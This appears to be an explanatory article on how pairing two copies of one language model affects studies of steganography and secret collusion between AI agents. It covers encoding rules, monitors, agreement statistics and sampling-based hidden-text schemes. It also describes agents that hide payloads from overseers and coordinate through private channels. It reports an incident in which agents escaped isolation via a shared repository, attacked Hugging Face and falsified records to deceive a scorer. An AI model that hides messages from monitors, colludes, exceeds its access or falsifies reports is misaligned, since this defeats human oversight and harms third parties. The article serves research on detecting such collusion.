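# Same-model sender–receiver pairs in studies of steganography and covert collusion between language-model agents

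## What a same-model pair is and why it could affect the result

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside a text, image or recording that looks harmless. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a version of this. One model hides a word or number in an ordinary-looking paragraph, and another works out what it is. Researchers test how well models manage this and how often a reader in between notices. In most of these experiments, one model does both jobs, with one copy writing and another reading. This is simple and cheap, but it may overstate how well models can pass hidden messages, because two copies of one model have much more in common than two different models do.

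### The prisoners' problem

The standard scenario for hidden communication comes from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, who presented it at a conference in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will punish them if he finds anything like a code. The prisoners accept these terms because they cannot coordinate without letters. Their letters must look innocent to the warden but tell the other prisoner more than the warden sees.

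Simmons had a real case in mind. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to transmit certain facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their locations. Each host country therefore needed to be sure that the other side's equipment was not hiding forbidden data in the permitted report. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how that assurance could fail. In its simplest case, two different encrypted strings decrypt to the same permitted report. The host decrypts whichever string the equipment sends and sees only the report it expected. The intended recipient knows the secret keys behind both strings, so he can also tell which one was sent. This gives him one extra bit of information, a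 yes or a no, that the host misses.

Encryption alone would not help the prisoners, because the warden could still see that a letter was in cipher and would act on that. Steganography, as Hopper, Langford and von Ahn describe it in *Provably Secure Steganography*, hides the existence of the message itself. Anderson and Petitcolas add a condition from ordinary cryptography, that one should assume the warden knows the method. The prisoners' safety then rests on a secret key they have "somehow managed to share". Anything the prisoners have in common and the warden lacks can partly serve as a key, and two copies of a language model have much in common from the start.

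Anderson and Petitcolas call a warden who alters messages active and one who only reads them passive. They describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" In experiments with language models, the active warden is usually another model that rewords the text before passing it on.

### From prisoners to language-model agents

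A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task with some freedom in how it proceeds, often using tools such as a browser or an email account. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) define a multi-agent system as a network of two or more interacting AI agents that make their own decisions and may hold private information. They argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Secret collusion is one way this could happen. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) use the term for agents that coordinate against a system's intended rules through hidden channels that look like innocent communication. This definition does not require intent to deceive. Hidden coordination might arise merely because it helps the agents reach a badly specified goal that they were trained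 or rewarded for.

In an example from *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), two agents coordinate a military evacuation. One has classified intelligence about enemy positions, while the other plans the routes and has no clearance to see it. Both earn their reward when people get home safely, so leaking the intelligence is a shortcut to their shared goal, even though the leak could expose the source.

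In these experiments, the sender is the model instance that writes a text meant to carry hidden information, and the receiver is the instance that tries to recover it. Many papers call them the encoder and decoder. The payload is the hidden information, typically a short word, a number or one option out of a few. The monitor, in the role of the warden, is a model or person that reads the text and judges whether it hides something. An encoding rule links payloads to features of the text. The experimenters may give the agents a rule or leave them to find one. The usual score is the recovery rate, the share of trials in which the receiver returns the correct payload.

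Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that a rule may specify how to turn a payload into a string of symbols without specifying how those symbols appear in the text. The symbols could be visible characters, or they could correspond to some property of the words, and the sender and receiver have to settle on the same choice. Motwani and colleagues state the general requirement that the pair must share a set of possible payloads, a way of writing them into a text and a way of reading them out, and must arrive at all of these without discussing them. If the experimenters have left a gap in the rule, two copies of one model might well fill it the same way.

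### Models, instances and families

A model, as the term is used here, is a fixed set of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training has produced and that determine how the model responds to an input. An instance is one run of the model with its own context, meaning its instructions, messages and records. A hundred people talking to the same chatbot at once are using a hundred instances. Each begins with no memory of earlier runs and no awareness of the others, but all have the same skills and temperament, as the philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers draws a finer distinction between the abstract model, the hardware that runs it and the thread of a particular conversation. In a steganography experiment, the sender and receiver have separate threads, and only the sender's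 contains the payload.

A same-model pair is a sender and a receiver that are separate instances of one model, with identical weights. In a cross-model pair, the sender and receiver are different models, which may come from the same developer.

Identical weights can be hard to guarantee for models that a company serves over the internet. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name from the Claude 4.6 generation onward refers to one fixed set of weights, but some shorter names for earlier models are aliases that point to the most recent version. Researchers who used such an alias and ran their senders and receivers in different months could have unknowingly paired two different models. The software around a model, including its safety filters and the procedure that picks each next word, can also change and slightly shift the model's behavior even if the weights stay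 the same. These effects are probably minor, but they are a reason to record the exact model name and the date of each run.

A model family is a group of related models that a developer releases under a common name. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as one family, and the name "gpt-5.6" refers to Sol. Sol writing to Sol is a same-model pair, while Sol writing to Luna is a cross-model pair, although Sol may well have more in common with Luna than with a Claude model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, so a fine-tuned copy is closely related to the original but is no longer the same model.

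### What a pair can share

Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's knowledge into local knowledge, which is in its context, and global knowledge, which is in its weights. This division helps classify what a sender and a receiver can have in common.

| What the two have in common | Where it is | Can two different models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | Weights | No |
| Habits from training | Weights | In part |
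| A supplied encoding rule or key | Context | Yes |
| Expectations about likely payloads | Weights and context | Largely |
| Interaction history | Context | Yes |

Only the identical weights, and the complete match of habits that comes with them, require using one model twice.

One branch of steganography requires the sender and receiver to use identical weights. A program hides the payload in the random choices that a text or image generator makes as it produces its output, and the receiving program has to recompute the same probabilities to read the payload. For text, *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) therefore lists the language model among the things both sides must have beforehand, along with a secret key and the opening text. For images, *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) requires the same model,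 prompt and settings. In these methods, the model is a tool that any two people with the same file can use. Agents in collusion experiments, by contrast, mostly read a text and try to work out what it might mean, so the weights matter mainly because of the habits they produce.

Such habits include which word a model tends to produce first, how it tends to order a list, and which of several possible codes it tends to choose. Two copies of a model share all of these habits, while two different models share some because their developers trained them on much of the same public text. How large that overlap is can be hard to predict.

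People also coordinate through shared habits. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two had made no arrangement and could not talk. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station (*The Strategy of Conflict*, 1980; first published in 1960). He explained why in an interview published as *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005). Many of the people he asked were students in 1950s New England, where most men and women attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and because all their trains went to Grand Central, they met at the information desk. Later students almost never gave that answer. Schelling called the station a focal point, an option that each party chooses because each expects the other to choose it, and it worked for people with the same habits. Two copies of a model resemble two students from the same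 year. However, a warden who had also been to college in New England could have predicted the meeting place.

When the experimenters write a rule or key into both agents' contexts, any model that can follow instructions can use it, so the sender and receiver don't need to be the same model. Two copies of one model may still be more likely to interpret a vague rule the same way.

If every payload is a common English word, a receiver that makes out most of the letters can guess the rest. Tailor and colleagues warn that a receiver may return the payload it expects instead of the one in the text. If that guess matches the payload the sender was given, it still counts as a successful recovery. Any model that knows English has such expectations, but copies of the same model might agree more closely on which word is likely.

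Interaction history is the record of earlier exchanges and outcomes that an agent keeps in its context. A monitor that judges each message separately has no such record. In Dineen and colleagues' setting, the sender and receiver play many rounds, and each keeps its own record. Both records start empty, the weights never change, and both agents learn after each round whether the receiver guessed right. The researchers can therefore separate agreement that exists before the first message from agreement that develops through feedback. Shared habits can produce the initial agreement. Any two models that can learn from a record can develop the rest, although copies of the same model might do so sooner if they start closer together.

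Differences in general skill also make a high same-model score difficult to interpret. The same-model advantage is the extra success of same-model pairs after accounting for each model's skill as a sender and as a receiver. Suppose that when model A writes, A recovers 80% of the payloads and model B recovers 75%, and that when B writes, A recovers 40% and B recovers 35%. A paired with itself does far better than the mixed pairs, which average 57.5%, but the two same-model pairs also average 57.5%, so the same-model advantage is zero. A scores highly with itself because it is the better sender by 40 points, whichever model reads, and the better receiver by 5 points, whichever model writes. An experiment that ran only A with A could not have separated this skill from an effect of identical weights.

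### Three versions of the question

Whether a same-model score is too high depends on what one wants to learn from it.

If the concern is agents that work for different owners, such as a customer's assistant from one company and a shop's sales agent from another, the score may overstate or understate what two different models could do. It is too high if there is a same-model advantage, but it can also be too low. In the example above, A reads B's messages better than B does. To find out, researchers have to keep the same sender and change the receiver.

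The question also applies to two copies in deployment. Companies run many instances of the same model at once, and giving them separate tasks does not always stop them from communicating. In OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident, which Dineen and colleagues mention, agents with separate tasks used shared infrastructure as an unauthorized message board. A same-model pair is the right pair to test for this concern, so any overstatement of the risk must come from the contexts the copies are given. In the laboratory, both copies may know that there is a payload and have the same rule and matching instructions. Deployed copies may have different instructions, tools and histories, and may not know that the other agent is a copy. The informative test therefore keeps the weights identical and removes the information that the experimenters put in both contexts.

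The third version concerns what a monitor would miss. The recovery rate alone can't establish this, since a receiver may recover a payload that any attentive reader would also have spotted. What a monitor misses depends largely on what it can do and which model it is. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that only read the messages from those that can also inspect the agents' internal states and simulate their behavior, and they allow for active monitors that insert their own messages. If the monitor is a different model, the pair's common habits might serve as a key that it lacks. If it is a third copy of the same model, it shares those habits, and the pair can hide a payload from it only by relying on instructions and records that it does not see.

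## How the early collusion studies paired their models

Motwani and colleagues ran most of their 2024 tests with two copies of the same model. Three later studies, two of which Tailor and colleagues describe briefly, are also relevant to how models were paired. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues used rewards to elicit hidden communication, through both weight updates and in-context feedback, and then tested countermeasures. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues studied both prompted and trained models, and whether explicit guidance about the method helped. In *COLOSSEUM* (2026), Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues audited teams of agents for collusion over a private channel.

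| Study and test | Sender | Receiver | Monitor | Cross-model pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues: hidden word | Six models in turn | Copy of the sender | Model not stated | None reported |
| Motwani and colleagues: OpenAI's steganography test | Model not stated | Same model as the monitor | Same model as the receiver | None reported |
| Motwani and colleagues: agreeing on a code | Five models in turn | Copy of the sender | None | None reported |
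| Motwani and colleagues: colors and names | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | None planned, but training may have made the weights differ |
| Mathew and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Karpov and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Nakamura and colleagues: private channel | 19 models in turn | Same model as the sender | Usually GPT-5.4, as judge | Mixed teams left to future work |

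"Not checked" means that the entry is unresolved, though the original paper may well give the information. The short descriptions in later papers give neither the models nor the scores. Nakamura and colleagues add that Mathew and colleagues trained sender–receiver pairs. Two copies of the same model can become different models if they are trained separately.

### What the 2024 tests measured

In the main test by Motwani and colleagues, the sender hid a single secret word in a short message and the receiver tried to name it. A monitor, which they called the overseer, intercepted the message and also tried to name the word. Only the sender and receiver had a paragraph from a Wikipedia article written in December 2023, which was too recent to be in the models' training data. A run succeeded only if the receiver named the word and the overseer did not.

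GPT-4 scored highest, at 26%. The table lists this score for each model and the results of three tests in which two copies of a model had to agree on a code without communicating.

| Model | Word passed undetected | Agreed on a simple scheme | Agreed on a complex scheme | Agreed on a scheme written as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | No score | No score | No score |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 6% | 16% | 12% |
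| Llama 2 70B | 7% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% | 12% | 8% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 56% | 16% | 22% |

These models are all several generations old, so their scores are not an estimate of what current models can do. The scores also have no error bars, so differences of a few points, such as the one between the two Llama models, may be noise.

A run counted toward the 26% only if the receiver found the word and the overseer did not. The paper gives only this combined score, so GPT-4 may have recovered the word far more often than 26% of the time. The score also doesn't show whether it helped that the receiver was a copy of the sender. In the paper's worked example, the receiver finds the word by comparing the message with the shared paragraph, which any capable model that had the paragraph could have tried.

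Motwani and colleagues conclude that colluding models may gain an advantage even over equally capable overseers. This test only weakly supports that conclusion, because the overseer lacked the paragraph, which put it at a disadvantage regardless of its capability. In their earlier test, published by OpenAI, the overseer and the receiver were the same model and had exactly the same information. The only difference was that the overseer first had to decide whether the text hid anything. On average, the models succeeded undetected less than 10% of the time.

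They considered OpenAI's setup unrealistic because a real overseer could assume that every message hides something, which would put it in the same position as the receiver.

 

The low score is still informative because the overseer shared all of the receiver's habits, so any undetected success must have come from the receiver's extra step or from chance. The two tests differ in too many ways for the gap between their scores to measure the paragraph's effect.

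The agreement tests come closer to isolating shared habits, because no message passes between the two copies. Motwani and colleagues asked a sender and a receiver separately which encoding scheme they would use, and counted how often the answers matched. For simple schemes, agreement rose from 12% with GPT-3.5 to 56% with GPT-4. For complex schemes, Llama 2 7B, the weakest model with a score, tied with GPT-4, so the figures don't support the paper's claim that agreement on these schemes also rises with general ability.

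Two copies of the same model did not always make the same choice. In the paper's example of the simple test, the sender names a modern encryption standard and the receiver names the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The researchers also repeated the GPT-4 tests at a temperature of zero, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. At that setting, two copies with the same instructions should give nearly the same answer. Yet the sender and receiver agreed only 40% of the time on a simple scheme, 20% on a complex one and 40% on one written as code. Most of the disagreement probably came from differences in wording between the sender's and receiver's instructions.

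OpenAI also had a test in which a model tries to pick the same item from a list as a second instance of itself. GPT-4 matched its copy 49% of the time. Motwani and colleagues don't compare this with chance or with a different model, so it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on the shared weights. Two different models might also agree by picking the most obvious item.

Two smaller experiments tested whether rewards could produce a code. In one, a GPT-3.5 Turbo sender used one of seven first names to signal a color, and a GPT-3.5 Turbo receiver guessed which of five colors it meant. Both models saw the outcome of each attempt, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on the most successful runs. After two rounds, three of the five colors each had their own name, but red and blue shared one. The sender and receiver had separate training data, so by then they were probably no longer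 identical.

The other experiment involved two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that jointly chose between job applicants. Both had been trained on the same biased records, in which every applicant from a certain university got the same decision. Only one of them could see the applicants' universities. When an overseer penalized any mention of a university, the models changed their wording but failed to pass on even that one fact covertly, as did GPT-4.

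### Collusion over a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a private channel and measured whether the two used it against the rest of the team. They did not study hidden codes. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divide up a list of jobs according to skill and free time. The agents discuss the jobs, then each claims one or skips.

The researchers score both the agents' actions and their messages. An agent's regret is the reward it could have earned by its best choice, with everyone else's choices fixed, minus the reward it earned. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the two on the private channel. A judge model, usually GPT-5.4, rates the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

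They ran 19 models with and without the private channel, chose the two agents at random and gave them no hint that they should collude. The channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 included zero, so there was no detectable gain from the agents' actions. A longer run with GPT-4.1 mini did show a gain of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), though the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high. When they instead told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models showed a positive advantage.

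The judge's ratings should also be treated with some caution. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge's ranking matched theirs fairly well on a plain question about collusion but less well on questions about manipulation. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of secrecy.

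The two agents write in plain language, so a different model could read everything they say. Using copies of one model could still affect the result in either direction. Copies may find it easier to plan together, but in the job-allocation task, two agents who claim the same job incur a penalty, so having the same preferences can hurt them. In some runs where the researchers told the coalition to use a particular persuasion tactic, its members converged on the same job, and their regret rose to as much as 2.77 times its usual level. The researchers attribute the convergence to that job being the best one for each member. Most of the experiments used teams that ran on one model, so it is unknown whether two different models would have avoided the clash.

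### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

In the hidden-word test, the sender's and receiver's instructions each describe the partner as a "clone", while the overseer's instructions mention only "another model". Even if the overseer was also GPT-4, its instructions gave it no reason to work out how it would have hidden the word.

According to Motwani and colleagues, telling agents that they share the same weights matters in theory. If all agents have identical weights and their starting instructions include that fact, the contents of the weights become common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Each copy can then ask what it would do in its partner's place, whereas copies that are unaware of each other have the same habits but no particular reason to rely on them.

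GPT-4 did not always reason well about playing a clone of itself. In one game, two players each ask for an amount between 1 and 10, and a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. When told that it was playing a clone, GPT-4 predicted that the clone would reason as it did and choose 8. GPT-4 then chose 7, although a clone that reasoned the same way would also have chosen 7.

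A later template, which Tailor and colleagues took from *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025), makes the same assumption. The sender is asked to hide a message that "another instance of yourself" can decode, and the receiver is told that another instance of itself wrote the text. Tailor and colleagues kept this wording when they passed messages between different models, so the receiver had false information about the author. The receiver could still read most of the messages that followed the supplied rule.

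The wording makes it harder to interpret a high same-model score. The score may be high because the two models have the same weights, because the sender was told that they do, or both. A sender told to expect a different model might write more explicitly, which would help any receiver but probably also the monitor. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the weights and the instructions independently. That would include pairing copies that aren't told they are copies, and different models that are told they are different.

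### Cost, worst cases and realism

One reason to use the same model twice is that it requires fewer runs. With six models, a same-model design needs six batches of messages and six batches of readings, while having every model read every sender's messages would take 36 batches of readings. But researchers can save the messages and give each sender just one outside reader, which adds only six batches. The agreement tests would need no new runs, because each copy gave its answer separately and GPT-4's existing answers as sender could be compared with Mixtral's as receiver. Motwani and colleagues published their outputs, so others could make this comparison too.

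Cost is a better reason for using same-model pairs when agents hold a conversation, because every new pairing needs new runs. The 19 models in the private-channel study could form 171 mixed pairs. Nakamura and colleagues spent about $2,000 and, to save money, compared only six models across all of their tasks. Testing every mixed pair would have been expensive, but testing a few would not.

Another possible reason for using a copy is that it is the worst case for safety. The same-model score is an upper limit, and a low score reassuring, only if no available receiver understands a model better than its copy does. Llama 2 7B passed a word undetected to another Llama 2 7B in 9% of runs, but the score could well have been higher with GPT-4, a much stronger model, as the receiver. A safety test that looks for the worst case should therefore include the strongest receiver available as well as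 a copy.

The third reason is realism, since there is good evidence that agents from one developer do meet. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days to study the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated. Some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared repository for software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

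The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. There were far more agents than models, so many agents on the board must have run on the same model as one another, while others were dealing with a different model. METR also describes agents that teamed up with their "exact duplicates", but these were agents with the same task, not necessarily the same model. The incident is therefore a reason to test both same-model pairs and pairs of different models from the same developer.

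It provides no evidence about hidden codes. The agents wrote to each other in clumsy but readable English, and the investigators could sort the messages by topic afterward. Some agents tried to deceive the benchmark's scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The agents discussed this deception openly on the board.

These agents developed conventions as they went, such as set words for pausing or vetoing a project, and any agent that read the board could learn them. Unlike a laboratory pair, they did not start with a partner, a shared paragraph or an encoding rule.

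## How shared habits raise success, in theory

In Motwani and colleagues' agreement tests, two copies of a model had to name the same encoding scheme without communicating, so they could succeed reliably only if both tended to make the same choice. A short calculation shows how much more often two copies should agree than two different models.

### Picking a code without communicating

Suppose that a sender and a receiver each pick one code from the same list, and that the payload gets through only if they pick the same one. Model A picks code i with probability pᵢ, and model B picks it with probability qᵢ. These probabilities describe the models' habits. If the picks are independent, two copies of A both pick code i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Adding this up over all the codes gives the rate at which A agrees with its copy:

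AA = Σpᵢ²

Likewise, BB = Σqᵢ², and A and B agree at the rate AB = BA = Σpᵢqᵢ, where the first letter is the sender and the second is the receiver.

The same-model advantage is the average score of the two same-model pairs minus the average score of the two cross-model pairs:

same-model advantage = (AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

Differences in general skill cancel out, as they did in the earlier example with models A and B, but only if skill adds the same number of points with every partner. Suppose that A never makes mistakes, while B garbles half the messages it sends and misreads half of those it receives. The scores are then 100% for AA, 50% for AB and BA, and 25% for BB. The formula gives same-model pairs an advantage of 12.5 points, although shared habits played no part.

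For the agents that pick from a list, putting in the rates of agreement gives:

(Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2Σpᵢqᵢ) / 2 = ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The advantage is never negative, because a square is never negative. It is zero only when both models pick any given code equally often, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when each model always picks a single code and the two models' codes differ.

Suppose model A chooses among three codes with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and model B with probabilities q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Two copies of A agree at a rate of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, as do two copies of B. A and B agree at a rate of 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.29, so same-model pairs have an advantage of 0.25.

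The effect on the recovery rate is usually somewhat smaller, because a receiver with the wrong code can still recover the right payload by chance. If there are four possible payloads and a wrong code amounts to a random guess, copies recover 65.5% of the payloads and different models recover 46.75%, a difference of 18.75 points.

The advantage also depends on how randomly the models choose a code. If each model always chose its most likely code, two copies of the same model would always agree and A and B never would, so the advantage would rise from 0.25 to 1. The same two models can therefore show a small advantage at one sampling temperature and a large one at another.

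Even when the advantage is positive, a model can do better with a different model than with its own copy. Suppose a third model, C, always picks code 1. A agrees with C 70% of the time but with its own copy only 54% of the time, because C always picks A's most frequent code, while the copy's choices vary as much as A's. The advantage for A and C is still positive, at 0.07, because C always agrees with its own copy. An experiment that kept A as the sender and only swapped the receiver would find that A's copy did worse than C.

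Researchers who train agents for cooperative games make a similar comparison. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a cross-play matrix, a table of scores for every pairing of agents, including each agent with itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) compares agents' average score with partners from other training runs to their score with the partners they trained with. Subtracting the average of the matrix's other cells from the average of its diagonal gives the same-model advantage for two models, or the average advantage over all possible pairs for more than two.

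In these games the gap can be very large. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by practicing with a fixed partner. Each pair settles at random on swerving left or right, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. However, the partners in each pair had practiced together, and different language models share some habits from the start, so there is less reason to expect such a large gap with language models.

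### Where the result stops holding

The proof assumes that a model has the same habits as a sender and as a receiver. But choosing a code to write in is a different task from guessing which code somebody else has used, and the two agents usually have different instructions. If the habits differ by role, the advantage becomes half the sum, over all the codes, of

(A's sending probability − B's sending probability) × (A's receiving probability − B's receiving probability)

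The advantage of pairing copies of the same model can be negative. This happens if A sends with the habits p from the example above and receives with the habits q, and B does the reverse. Copies then agree 29% of the time and different models 54%, so the advantage is −0.25.

Such differences between roles seem to occur. They would help explain why two copies of GPT-4 often disagreed in Motwani and colleagues' test, even at a temperature of zero. In one of Dineen and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Sol read Claude Sonnet 5's messages well above chance, but Sonnet read Sol's no better than chance.

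The proof also assumes that the receiver commits to one code. A receiver with time to think could try several and keep the one that produces a sensible word. In the example, a receiver that tries codes 1 and 2 covers 90% of A's picks and 90% of B's, so all four pairs score 90% and the advantage disappears. In *ConventionPlay*, an adaptive agent can similarly follow more than one convention, depending on its partner. Trying several codes works only if the receiver can tell a correct reading from a wrong one. This is easy if the payload is an English word and the wrong codes produce gibberish, but not if the payload is a random number, because a wrong number looks just as plausible.

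If the experimenters supply a complete encoding rule, neither model has to choose a code. Both use the supplied one with probability 1, so p and q are equal and this source of advantage disappears. This is consistent with Tailor and colleagues' finding that Claude and GPT could each read nearly all of the other's messages when the messages followed a supplied rule. A vague rule would leave the models some choice.

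Finally, the calculation treats habits as fixed, but an agent may choose differently depending on who it thinks its partner is. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested two theories of how people coordinate without talking. Cognitive hierarchy theory holds that people reason from shared beliefs about what others would be inclined to choose before thinking about it. Team reasoning theory holds that they ask, roughly, what the two of them should do as a team. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people may well do both.

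A language model may likewise pick one code when told its partner is a clone and another when told its partner is a stranger. The p in AA would then differ from the p in AB, so the advantage could be negative.

### Estimating agreement from a sample

Nobody knows a model's exact probabilities, but researchers can run it many times and count its answers. Bardsley and colleagues used a measure called the coordination index:

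Σmₐ(mₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of answers and mₐ is the number of times answer a occurs. The index is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the sample, without replacement, are the same.

Suppose that model A picks code 1 six times in ten runs, code 2 three times and code 3 once. The index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.40. Squaring the observed shares gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is too high because it counts each answer as a match with itself.

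This matters here because the error affects only the same-model scores. Suppose that model B picks code 1 three times, code 2 six times and code 3 once. Comparing each of A's ten answers with each of B's never compares an answer with itself, and it gives (6×3 + 3×6 + 1×1) / 100 = 0.37. The same-model advantage is 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03 with the coordination index, but 0.46 − 0.37 = 0.09 with squared shares, which is three times as large. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, and with a hundred runs it would be about a tenth as large.

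Noise can also push an estimate from a small sample below zero, even though the true value in the simple model can't be negative. If A and B both gave the counts 6, 3 and 1, the estimate would be 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06.

The index applies to repeated answers to one question. When the sender and receiver have different instructions, researchers should instead compare the sender's answers with the receiver's, even if both come from the same model.

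The order of the options also matters. Suppose a list of three codes is shuffled for each run and both agents always pick the first one. Over many runs, each code comes up a third of the time, so the agreement rate estimated from the pooled counts is about 0.33. But any two agents with this habit agree every time if they see the list in the same order.

Bardsley and colleagues also report a normalized version, which multiplies the index by the number of options so that random picking scores 1. In the example, 0.40 with three codes becomes 1.2, only slightly better than random. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, applied the index to more than 20 language models and found that models from the same family agree more.

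### What a message carries and what the receiver reads

So far, the two agents have either agreed on a code or failed to. In practice, a sender may use a certain wording for a certain payload only some of the time, and a receiver may read it correctly only some of the time. Dineen and colleagues define a measure for this, which they call compatibility, or J. It is the share of payloads that a receiver should recover on average when each payload is equally likely, every message arrives and neither agent's interaction history changes. With K possible payloads:

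J = (1/K) Σₛ Σₜ w(t | s) × r(s | t)

Here w(t | s) is the probability that the sender writes text t when the payload is s, and r(s | t) is the probability that the receiver guesses s after reading t. If there are K payloads and K texts, and each agent matches them up at random, J averages 1/K, or 25% with four payloads.

A low J can mean that the messages contain little information about the payload, or that they contain it and the receiver misses it. To tell these apart, Dineen and colleagues also calculate V, the best score that any receiver could achieve with the same sender:

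V = (1/K) Σₜ maxₛ w(t | s)

This ideal receiver uses the sender's probability of writing each text for each payload, and it always guesses the payload for which the text is most likely. J can never exceed V because, for any given text, the actual receiver's guess probabilities add up to 1. Its expected score is therefore a weighted average of the values w(t | s), which can't exceed the largest of them. V lies between 1/K and 1, while J can fall to 0 if the receiver is always wrong.

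Suppose the payload is yes or no and the sender has two sentences to choose from. In 70% of runs it uses sentence 1 for yes and sentence 2 for no, and in the other 30% it does the reverse.

| Receiver | J | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads sentence 1 as yes in 70% of runs, as a copy might | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Always reads sentence 1 as yes | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Reads sentence 1 as yes in only 30% of runs | 42% | 70% | 28 points |

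V depends only on the sender, so it is the same in every row, but J changes with the receiver. The copy does better than the receiver with the opposite habit but worse than the receiver that always assumes the sender's usual choice. This is another reason not to treat a same-model score as an upper limit.

If V is close to 1/K, trying other receivers is pointless because none could do much better than guess. If V is high and J is low, a different receiver, or a monitor that knew the sender's habits, might recover payloads that a copy of the sender misses. In one of Dineen and colleagues' games, a decoding table fitted to the final messages recovered the payloads of round-four messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time. A same-model receiver's failure to recover a payload is therefore weak evidence that a message is harmless.

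V is much harder to measure when the sender writes freely. Nearly every text in a sample will be unique, so it will appear with only one payload. Applying the formula to the raw sample would then give a V close to 100%, even if the wording had nothing to do with the payload. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a decoder to some of the messages and testing it on others. Apart from sampling error, the decoder's score is a lower bound on V.

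### Why some schemes need the same model

The schemes mentioned earlier that hide a payload in a model's random choices need the same model on both sides. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In these schemes, the payload guides the pick, and the receiving program uses its own model's probabilities to work backward from the text to the payload. If its probabilities differ from the sender's, it will generally arrive at a different payload.

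Early work on the method therefore assumed a shared model. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019), the sender and receiver have "the exact same language model", which forms part of their key. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways of hiding messages in text and describes a shared model and prompt as the common setup for those that use a language model. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), Norelli and Bronstein point out that decoding with their method would fail with even a slightly different version of the right model. An attacker who had the secret prompt but didn't know the model would have no feasible way to recover the message.

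Even identical weights may not be enough for the receiver to recover a message. Computers round the numbers they add up, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between types of chip. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested two established schemes with three open models. A receiver that exactly repeated the sender's computation on the same type of chip recovered every message. Receivers that ran the same model on a different type of chip, or a smaller model from the same family, recovered none. The probabilities on the two chips differed by only about 1% per token, but each step in both schemes depends on the one before, so one error corrupts everything after it.

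The success of such a scheme with one model is not evidence of shared habits, because the scheme relies on both sides having the same token probabilities. The schemes also require control over the program that picks the tokens, which an agent that only writes text normally lacks. Guo, Vithana and colleagues (2026) add in *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* that agents from separate deployments rarely share the necessary probabilities.

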